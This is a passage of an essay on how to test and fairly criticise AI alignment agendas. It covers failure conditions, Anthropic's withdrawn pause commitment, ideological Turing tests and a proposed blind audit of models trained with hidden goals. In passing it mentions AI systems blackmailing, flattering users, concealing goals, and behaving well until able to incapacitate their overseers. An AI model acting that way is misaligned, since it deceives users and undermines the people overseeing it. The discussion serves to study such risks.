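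OpenAI's "Introducing Superalignment" said in a footnote that solving superintelligence alignment included convincing the machine-learning and safety community that it had been solved. This was a demanding standard because it let outsiders judge the result, though that community has no agreed way of doing so. The post also said that success was not guaranteed, so missing the July 2027 deadline would not contradict any prediction it made.

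The plan broke down long before the deadline. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is little evidence about whether AI can help people supervise more capable AI, or whether an automated researcher would work, and OpenAI still intends to build one. If someone says in 2027 that the approach failed, its defenders can answer that OpenAI never properly tried it. The promise of computing power would have been the easiest part to check, because OpenAI could have reported each year how much the team had used.

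### ARC's counterexamples

ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge used a much stricter rule for individual proposals. One researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, which is supposed to state what an AI knows. Another tries to describe a plausible way for the training to go wrong. If the second researcher can describe one, even an unlikely one, the proposal is defeated, and the first has to change it or start again.

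For example, someone might propose training the reporter on cases where people can tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. The reporter may learn to say what the AI knows, or it may learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers throughout training and differ only when somebody fakes what the cameras show, which is when the operators most need the truth.

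The rule works well for judging proposals because ARC accepted it in advance and a critic can apply it without waiting for an experiment. Christiano asked Soares for this kind of counterexample in 2022. The rule is deliberately harsh, since it rejects any method with a conceivable failure, even one that might work on the systems companies build.

ARC's rule for rejecting proposals is much less useful for judging the agenda as a whole. ARC dropped most of the approaches in the 2021 report and carried on. The rule permits this because it doesn't set a number of failed proposals after which ARC should give up. Christiano's estimate of about a 10% chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals partly fills this gap, because a critic can ask why the estimate is still 10% if several more approaches fail.

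### Casper's predictions about sparse autoencoders

Critics can commit themselves in advance too. In May 2024 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do, with a probability for each. The Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list. He gave 99%, 95% and 80% to three kinds of demonstration that earlier papers had already included, such as strengthening a hand-picked feature and watching the model's behaviour change. He gave between 5% and 25% to seven more demanding results, including finding and removing a harmful behaviour by hand (25%) and detecting jailbreaks as inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly (15%).

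The paper came out later that month. By Casper's count, it contained the three familiar demonstrations and none of the other seven. He gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it did not do, where p was his probability:

0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74.

The paper did 3 things, 0.74 fewer than the 3.74 Casper had expected. He concluded that it had underperformed, and began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work did more for the company's image than for safety.

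The score is weak support for that worry. If the seven harder results were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave a 33% chance that none of them would happen. Anthropic had also never agreed that its paper should achieve these results. Casper's better argument was that the paper did not compare sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of doing the same tasks. Google DeepMind's team made such a comparison the following year, and the simpler method did better.

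Casper's list had no date either. When he wrote a second list, about the next paper from any of three companies, someone at Google DeepMind, evidently Rohin Shah, objected that the outcome would depend on what a team happened to put in one paper, and advised him to predict what would happen by a given day. A user of the prediction market Manifold had already set a date for the original list, asking whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025. The user presumed the answer was no and invited objections instead of checking each item. Since three of the items had already happened, that answer means only that researchers achieved fewer than five of the other seven.

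In 2024 another market gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders or something similar would beat simpler methods on a practical task within a year. Casper thought this was too low, so he was not simply betting against the method.

After the negative results of 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argued that sparse autoencoders are less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but powerful for discovering new ones. The paper says this distinction cleanly separates the existing failures from the existing successes. Its authors drew the distinction after seeing both, so the clean fit is not surprising. They could turn it into a failure condition by naming a discovery task, a simpler method that sparse autoencoders should beat at that task, and a deadline.

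### Whether arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accused MIRI of having no failure conditions for its theory. They complained that the AI safety community has no single text that critics can answer, and chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. They accepted that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence about a superintelligence that does not exist, but argued that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

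Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases they thought fitted their theory that training gives AI "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail and flattery are human behaviours. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

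The comparison leaves out the training, which is the reason for discounting the friendliness. Still, if bad behaviour supports the theory, good behaviour has to count against it at least slightly. The critics called the theory untestable, but they also wrote that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If the theory predicts that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The two charges are consistent only if MIRI's supporters switch between a definite version of the theory and a vague one, and the essay leaves open whether they do.

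Barnett had made the same accusation in an earlier discussion, and one of the best replies compared AI to a fire in a room with a dog. Some people say the fire will grow and kill the dog, while others say it will go out. If it grows, the pessimists have predicted that much correctly, even though the dog is still alive. Similarly, people who expect an AI catastrophe predicted that AI would become general and pursue goals, while others thought it would remain a passive tool.

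Earlier events can therefore support a prediction about a final event, but only against rivals who thought those events less likely. Suppose pessimists and some optimists gave a 90% chance that capable AI agents would appear by a certain date, while people who expected passive tools gave 30%. If the agents appear by then, the odds on the pessimists' view triple relative to the passive-tool view and stay the same relative to the optimists' view. Barnett is one of those optimists, so MIRI needs an intermediate prediction that he would disagree with.

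The same defender argued that if two views make the same predictions, each is as unfalsifiable as the other. Someone replied that a theory on which the sky is green can be falsified, and so can a theory on which it is not green, but a theory that allows both cannot. The defender was right that shared predictions cannot settle a dispute between two views, but each side still has to rule something out.

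Other replies questioned the demand for data. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to accepting only empirical evidence. An engineer can show by calculation that a bridge will fall, but the calculation relies on measured strengths of materials, and MIRI's argument also needs evidence for its premises. Another commenter wrote that being hard to test does not make a claim false, and that people should be suspicious only when someone holds such a claim with high confidence. MIRI's leaders are highly confident in their claims, so this reply helps them less than it helps people who think a catastrophe is only possible.

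Defenders of the book also say that success with weak systems cannot show what will happen the first time an AI is strong enough to defeat its makers. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line between weak systems and dangerous ones. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut off but unable to take over the world. If such a stage comes, both sides could say now what they expect to see in it.

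A failure condition may also count against one researcher's view but not another's. Barnett described a robot, built between 2024 and 2029, that cleans a room as its owner intends, breaks no vases and lets people switch it off. He predicted that many alignment researchers would say they had never thought this was the hard part. He had taken the problem from a 2019 post that Shah co-wrote, and Shah agreed that his earliest picture of alignment had been wrong. But someone else cited an older comment in which a different researcher had warned that a method for protecting vases might not help with superintelligence. The robot would therefore count against Shah's earliest view but not against that researcher's.

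### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic accepted in advance a condition under which it would stop building AI, then withdrew it. The condition was part of a company policy, not a test of a theory in a research agenda, but its withdrawal shows what can happen when a condition becomes hard to keep.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards the company would need for dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

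Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic added that politics had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

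Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his post recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying that people should hold the company to it.

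Anthropic's commitment had always been weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause. The same danger exists whenever the only group judging whether a failure condition has been met is the group that would suffer if it were. Williams and Freund concluded that an honest change was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

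The new policy relies on public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The company commits to keep old versions of the goals available and to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. The policy is still changing, and Anthropic had issued version 3.3 by 26 May.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for the February decision. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Hendrycks directs the Center. The signatories may not agree on what Anthropic should have done instead, since, according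 to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, they include Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development.

The organisers were right that Anthropic gave up something it had encouraged people to rely on. Anthropic did discover that the thresholds were ambiguous, but the footnote shows that it had already foreseen the pressure from competitors. It also changed the policy before reaching the levels at which the policy would have been hardest to follow. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such levels within two years.

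On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. The company can evidently pause without having promised to, but this pause covers general release, whereas the old commitment also covered training.

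### Whether conditions would end good ideas too early

Karnofsky's warning about early commitments also applies to research. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought the field's work was very far from useful, but granted it is hard to be confident a new field won't work. Christiano expected debate to work on much smaller models than it needed, so a strict failure condition based on his expectations would have ended that research too soon.

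A budget with a review date avoids much of this difficulty, and of Feyerabend's objection about time limits, because the funder has to decide only how much to spend before the next review. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 30% chance of eventually working, and thinks a workable agenda has a 40% chance of reaching a milestone by each review and an unworkable one 5%. After one missed milestone, the chance that the agenda will work falls to 21%, and after three it is about 10%. Three misses don't show that the idea is false, but they give the funder good reason to move some of the money elsewhere. If the researchers had reached the first milestone, the chance would have risen to 77%.

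Reviews are useful only if the funder writes down beforehand what will happen to the budget if the research misses its target. Otherwise a group can hold a review every year and change nothing. Researchers can still work on the idea after a budget cut, and the funder can restore the money if they succeed.

### A failure condition for interpretability

The core claim of mechanistic interpretability as a way of finding hidden goals is that people who can study a model's internals will find goals that people who study only its behaviour would miss. The failure condition proposed here is the author's own, and no interpretability researcher has agreed to it.

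Anthropic has already run a smaller test, the hidden-goal exercise mentioned earlier. *Auditing hidden objectives* reports that all three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a fourth team that could only prompt the model failed. Because the training data contained clues, it is hard to tell how much the internals helped. In later work at Anthropic, AI auditors with a tool that describes activations in words could succeed without the training data, so the outcome of a stricter test is not obvious.

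The proposed condition is as follows:

- By 31 December 2028, an independent organisation trains 40 models, each with a different hidden goal.
- Two equally experienced groups of auditors get the same time and computing power. Both can send the models prompts, and neither sees the training data. Only one group can study the internals.
- Each group gives one answer per model. Judges who don't know which group wrote an answer decide whether it names the right goal.
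- The agenda fails the test if the group with access to the internals does not get at least five more answers right than the other group.
- If it fails, proponents stop citing the detection of hidden goals as a reason to fund the agenda. Funders halve the money they give for that purpose until a second test two years later.

If access to the internals raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, the agenda has about a 91% chance of passing. If access makes no difference and both groups succeed half the time, it has about a 16% chance of passing by luck. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely would put the probability that access helps at about 85% after a pass and 10% after a failure. These figures hold only if the 80 answers are independent.

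After a failure, proponents might object that planted goals differ from goals that arise in ordinary training, and critics might raise the same objection after a pass. Before the test, both sides should either accept planted goals as a fair substitute or agree on a better way to create the goals. Because every model in the test has a hidden goal, the test cannot measure false alarms.

A failure would count against a method, but neural networks might still have a structure that people can learn to read, and researchers who study it out of curiosity would have no reason to stop. Proponents who think the five-answer margin or the year 2028 is wrong can propose other figures, as long as they do so before anyone trains the models.

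## Steelmanning, ideological Turing tests and summaries checked by proponents

A failure condition is useful only if it tests something the proponents claim, so a critic still has to describe their view correctly. The methods proposed for this differ mainly in who judges the description: the critic, other people who share the view, or the proponents themselves.

### Steelmanning

A critic who steelmans a position answers the strongest version of it they can construct, whether or not anyone holds that version. This prevents an easy victory over a badly worded argument. But Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022; "ITT" stands for ideological Turing test) argues that critics should seldom steelman. What a person believes is a matter of fact, and the strongest similar argument is often not what they believe. Replacing a mistaken belief with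 a better one also makes the mistake harder to notice.

Bensinger quotes two people who dislike being steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that the improved versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Yudkowsky thinks steelmanning usually produces something weaker than the original. This is plausible because critics build the improved version from their own assumptions and leave out any reasons they haven't understood. For example, a critic might decide that assistance games make most sense as an explanation of why an AI should accept correction, which is how Lawrence Chan saw them. The critic's points could then all be correct without addressing Russell's proposal to build systems based on assistance games.

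Bensinger still recommends steelmanning as a way to come up with new ideas. Yudkowsky also allows it when critics use it to reveal their own assumptions, by saying which version of the claim they find most plausible. Bensinger is more critical of "charity", because people use the word both for finding out what someone thinks and for improving on it. Someone whose conclusion sounds absurd can call the critic uncharitable without saying what the better version is.

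Zack Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replied that he usually cares more about whether a claim is true than about who believes it. When a colleague suggests a flawed improvement to his code, he fixes the suggestion and uses it, and he wants to treat objections to his ideas the same way. Proponents can gain from doing this. In the shutdown dispute, Russell would have reached the objection MIRI had published if he had repaired the flawed paperclip illustration used by Scott Alexander, the go-between, instead of only explaining the flaw.

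One commenter on Davis's post suggested steelmanning positions but not people, which settles most of the disagreement. Critics who claim that a particular group's agenda will fail have to argue against that group's version. If they want to know whether any version could work, they should look for the best one and say whose it is.

### How an ideological Turing test works

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib (2011) to check a claim by Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, would pose as a liberal in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians. If the voters were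 only guessing, about one in six would pick the impostor.

In an ideological Turing test, people who hold a view judge whether a critic can state it accurately, and they should notice if the critic has replaced it with something else. Caplan also thought that it counts against a position if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. He allowed that this is a poor guide for highly idiosyncratic views, which include many alignment agendas.

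Within days of Caplan's post, a libertarian blogger tried to imitate a liberal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) reports that more readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded, partly because they already knew the blogger's real views. Alignment researchers would have the same problem, since many of them know one another's opinions and writing styles.

A raw success rate can mislead, so scoring the test requires a comparison. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular people, points out that Turing asked whether an interrogator would be wrong about a machine as often as about a man pretending to be a woman. In one ideological test, supporters and opponents of "social justice" activism imitated each other. Alas, Blog's *Intellectual Turing Test Results* reports that the two best imitations of an opponent convinced 85% and 75% of readers.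 But the writer of the second-best imitation had also submitted an honest entry, which tied for the most suspicious of those by genuine supporters.

A standard measure compares H, the share of genuine statements that judges accept as genuine, with F, the share of imitations they accept:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If judges accept 75% of both kinds, d′ is 0 and they cannot tell them apart. If they accept 75% of the imitations but 90% of the genuine statements, d′ is about 0.6, so they can partly tell the difference.

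### What the experiments found

Democrats and Republicans in the United States can imitate each other well, at least briefly. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, who collected the data in 2019. They had 902 people write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and asked a random half to lie about their party. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned a bonus for spotting the fakes. Readers did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party. A statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the genuine statements in ways that people missed. When the researchers tried GPT-4 as a judge in 2024, it accepted more fakes than people did.

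Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people for three reasons supporting their own side of a British controversy and three that the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with these reasons on a seven-point scale. A reason passed the absolute test if people on the imitated side agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if they rated it at least as highly as their average rating for their own side's reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

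| Writers | Side they imitated | Passed absolute test | Passed relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | Supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | Opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Supporters of Brexit | Opponents | 46% | 64% |
| Opponents of Brexit | Supporters | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' two scores differ so much because non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 on average. This rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass the relative test with a reason that left non-vegans neutral. The test was also easier than Caplan's because raters did not have to guess who was pretending, and the researchers had removed sarcastic remarks that might have given writers away. People who said they often read about the subject or argued with opponents did no better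 than others.

These results probably do not carry over to alignment agendas, because nearly everyone has heard the main arguments about Brexit or abortion, but few people could list the assumptions behind ARC's plan. A commenter on the American study also objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a real Turing test lets the judge ask questions. A critic of ARC could likewise repeat the diamond-in-the-vault example without knowing which facts an explanation may take as given.

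The judges also have to know the particular view. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), language models imitated one person using that person's records. Five strangers chose the best imitation more often than the person's real answers, but seven acquaintances chose the real answers most often. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a summary of ARC's plan could convince AI researchers in general and still seem wrong to the people working on it. A critic can also now ask a language model to write the statement. A convincing statement may still be accurate, but it is then weaker evidence that the critic understands the view.

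Few people know any one agenda well enough to judge an ideological Turing test on it, so panels are likely to be small. Suppose eight judges each compare a proponent's statement with the critic's, and the critic passes if no more than five of them spot the imitation. A critic whose statement was indistinguishable from a proponent's would pass 86% of the time. A critic whose mistakes gave each judge a 75% chance of spotting the imitation would still pass 32% of the time.

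Sometimes a critic cannot pass an ideological Turing test because the proponent has not managed to explain the view. When discussing Yudkowsky's theory of how capable AI systems pursue goals, Richard Ngo told him that "you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't". Ngo asked instead for successful advance predictions, which would help show whether the theory was precise or only an evocative metaphor.

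Taking the test may improve relations between opponents even if it doesn't make their descriptions more accurate. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for either their own side of a political issue or the opposite side. Those who argued the opposite side became less hostile to their opponents. This effect faded when they had argued in writing but was still present about two weeks later when they had debated.

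### Rapoport's rules

In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published four rules for critics, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic first restates the target's position so well that the target says, as quoted by Brand and colleagues, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". The critic then lists points of agreement and anything learned from the target, and may criticise only after that.

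Agreement and thanks make a target more willing to listen, but the opening restatement does most to prevent straw men. The critic has to put the position better than its holder did, which takes more than accuracy. Matolcsi could not even describe ARC's plan in a way its architects would accept. The rule can also hide a change of position. A proponent may be grateful for a restatement because it is more defensible than their original claim, which readers then never see criticized.

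### Shah's newsletter summary

Rohin Shah set himself a more modest standard in November 2021, when he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky his draft newsletter summary of their debate to check that he was not misrepresenting them. MIRI published the emails in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Going by the timestamps, both men replied within about three hours.

| Shah's draft | Objection | New wording |
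|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions | "His argument in this dialogue" (published) |
| Expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of an AI's plans | Yudkowsky does not divide up the problem this way, and the sentence rules out other solutions | Expect catastrophe "by default" (Yudkowsky's suggestion) |
| Yudkowsky finds it "plausible", though unlikely, that narrow AI could safely do better alignment research | Yudkowsky finds it implausible | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly already dangerous (Shah's suggestion) |
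| Ngo's proposals concern "narrow AI" | Ngo meant any AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency | Systems that are "less general or less agentic" than that (Ngo's suggestion) |
| Narrow AI can't destroy the world, because people would not carry out destructive plans | Ngo thinks plenty of people would | None suggested |

A critic who refuted the "main argument" in the uncorrected draft might have claimed to have refuted Yudkowsky's whole case. One who attacked Ngo for trusting people never to carry out destructive plans would have been attacking a straw man, even though it came from a careful and sympathetic colleague.

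The correction about plausibility turned into an argument. Yudkowsky wrote that AI capable of better alignment research is dangerous because that work is so powerful, and that asking for a safe version is like asking for "nonwet water". Ngo had to ask whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the idea or Shah's summary of it. Yudkowsky said he was rejecting the idea and would not presume to say whether Shah had summarised Ngo correctly. Shah then pointed out that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the "more plausible advance-specified miracles". But Shah's summary had left out that Yudkowsky would still consider it a miracle.

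The same thing happened with AI that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Shah's draft said that Yudkowsky considered this a possible improvement, but not a big one. Yudkowsky replied that plans powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous in human hands too, and that weaker plans would not help. Shah needed to know that Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement, but he could report the reason without accepting it.

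Shah also asked what role the argument played in Yudkowsky's thinking. He offered several possibilities, including that refuting it would change Yudkowsky's overall view a great deal or hardly at all. He said that if Yudkowsky couldn't tell him, he would describe it as the argument in that dialogue. Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022) uses essentially that description. It is accurate, but a critic can't learn from it whether the argument is worth refuting.

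Shah put his own opinion in a separate part of the draft, where he explained why he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. The replies corrected only the summary. Separating summary from opinion lets proponents check how a critic describes their views without editing the criticism.

### The discussion between Christiano and Alfour

A conversation can uncover misunderstandings that nobody would notice in a draft. On 11 December 2022, Christiano and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour held a written discussion on Slack, one of a series between Conjecture and people at other organisations. They exchanged lists of topics beforehand. Christiano began by guessing that Alfour knew his views better than he knew Alfour's. Conjecture published the transcript with a summary, so readers can check the summary against what was said.

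Christiano and Alfour at first seemed to disagree about how much of their investment AI developers would put into alignment. Christiano expected 5–50%, and Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano then predicted that Alfour would say much of this spending wasn't "real alignment". Alfour agreed, and said that investment was therefore a poor measure. Their underlying disagreement was about which research helps, and comparing percentages would not have settled it.

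Later they discussed Christiano's proposal to have AI supervisors evaluate the plans of other AI systems. Alfour asked how a supervisor would learn the techniques that the planning AI used. Christiano explained that both would be parts of the same model and see the same data, and noted that Jan Leike's proposal differed on this point. A critic who confused the two proposals could have written a whole critique of the wrong one.

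After these clarifications, Alfour's main worry was that a well-aligned model might become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned, including its tools and notes. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF and interpretability would not help with that risk, but he questioned whether it was a separate problem, since a well-supervised AI should already be weighing how its plans would affect later systems.

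They also disagreed about whether warnings would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano thought an experiment would be compelling evidence if it showed an AI behaving well until it was clever enough to incapacitate its overseer. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in experiments would persuade anyone. Both positions are specific enough to compare with what companies later do. Conjecture's summary does not report that either man changed his estimates, but it gives later critics a much better description of both views than the opening exchange about percentages does.

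### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what its results would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar for its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Its 22 participants, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

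The participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The Institute expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity in the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

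Participants could summarise each other's arguments in detail, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap that remained. Even a critic who describes an agenda perfectly should not expect its proponents to give it up. But the study concerned a forecast, which both groups could read in the same words. Misunderstanding may matter more in disputes about agendas that nobody has written down.

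### Whether critics need approval

All these methods take time, and the ones that work best also depend on the proponents' cooperation. Shah got quick answers, but he was a well-known colleague writing for a newsletter that Ngo and Yudkowsky had reason to care about. An unknown student might get no answer. If the field ignored every critique that proponents had not approved, proponents could block criticism by not replying, and outsiders would find it hardest to get their critiques considered. Davis does not expect people to pass an ideological Turing test before criticising him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

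Contact with proponents can also soften criticism. A critic who has had several friendly conversations with a researcher may hesitate to write that the researcher's agenda is worthless, particularly if the researcher also reviews grant applications and hires staff.

For these reasons, it seems that a critic should describe an agenda accurately but does not need its proponents to approve the description. The best argument against this view is that when an agenda has no canonical statement, only its proponents can say what it is, so their approval may be the only evidence of accuracy. This is a good reason to ask them, but proponents are more reliable about what they believe now than about what they wrote ten years ago, and the dispute over MIRI's claims showed that checking texts with known dates can correct errors on both sides. A critic of a company's practice needs approval even less, because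 how the company trains its models does not depend on how it would like the training described.

The following protocol gives proponents a fair chance to correct a critic without letting them prevent publication:

1. Name the people whose view you are criticising, and the dated texts you are relying on.
2. Summarise the view in a page or less, and quote the texts for any claim that the proponents might deny. Keep your objections out of the summary.
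3. Send the summary to the proponents. Ask them to mark each sentence as right, wrong or no longer their view, and to suggest new wording. Ask also which claim they would have to give up for the agenda to fail. Allow two weeks.
4. Correct any mistake about what they believe. If they reply with an argument that the view is true, answer it in the critique and leave the summary alone.
5. If they deny something that their text appears to say, print the quotation and the denial, with the date of each.
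6. If they do not answer, send one reminder and ask somebody else who knows the agenda, such as a former colleague. After another week, publish. Say whom you asked and when, and limit your conclusions to the texts you read. Do not treat silence as agreement or as evasion.
7. If they object after publication, add dated corrections and leave the original wording visible. If they say that the agenda has changed, ask which claim changed and check whether your objection depended on it.
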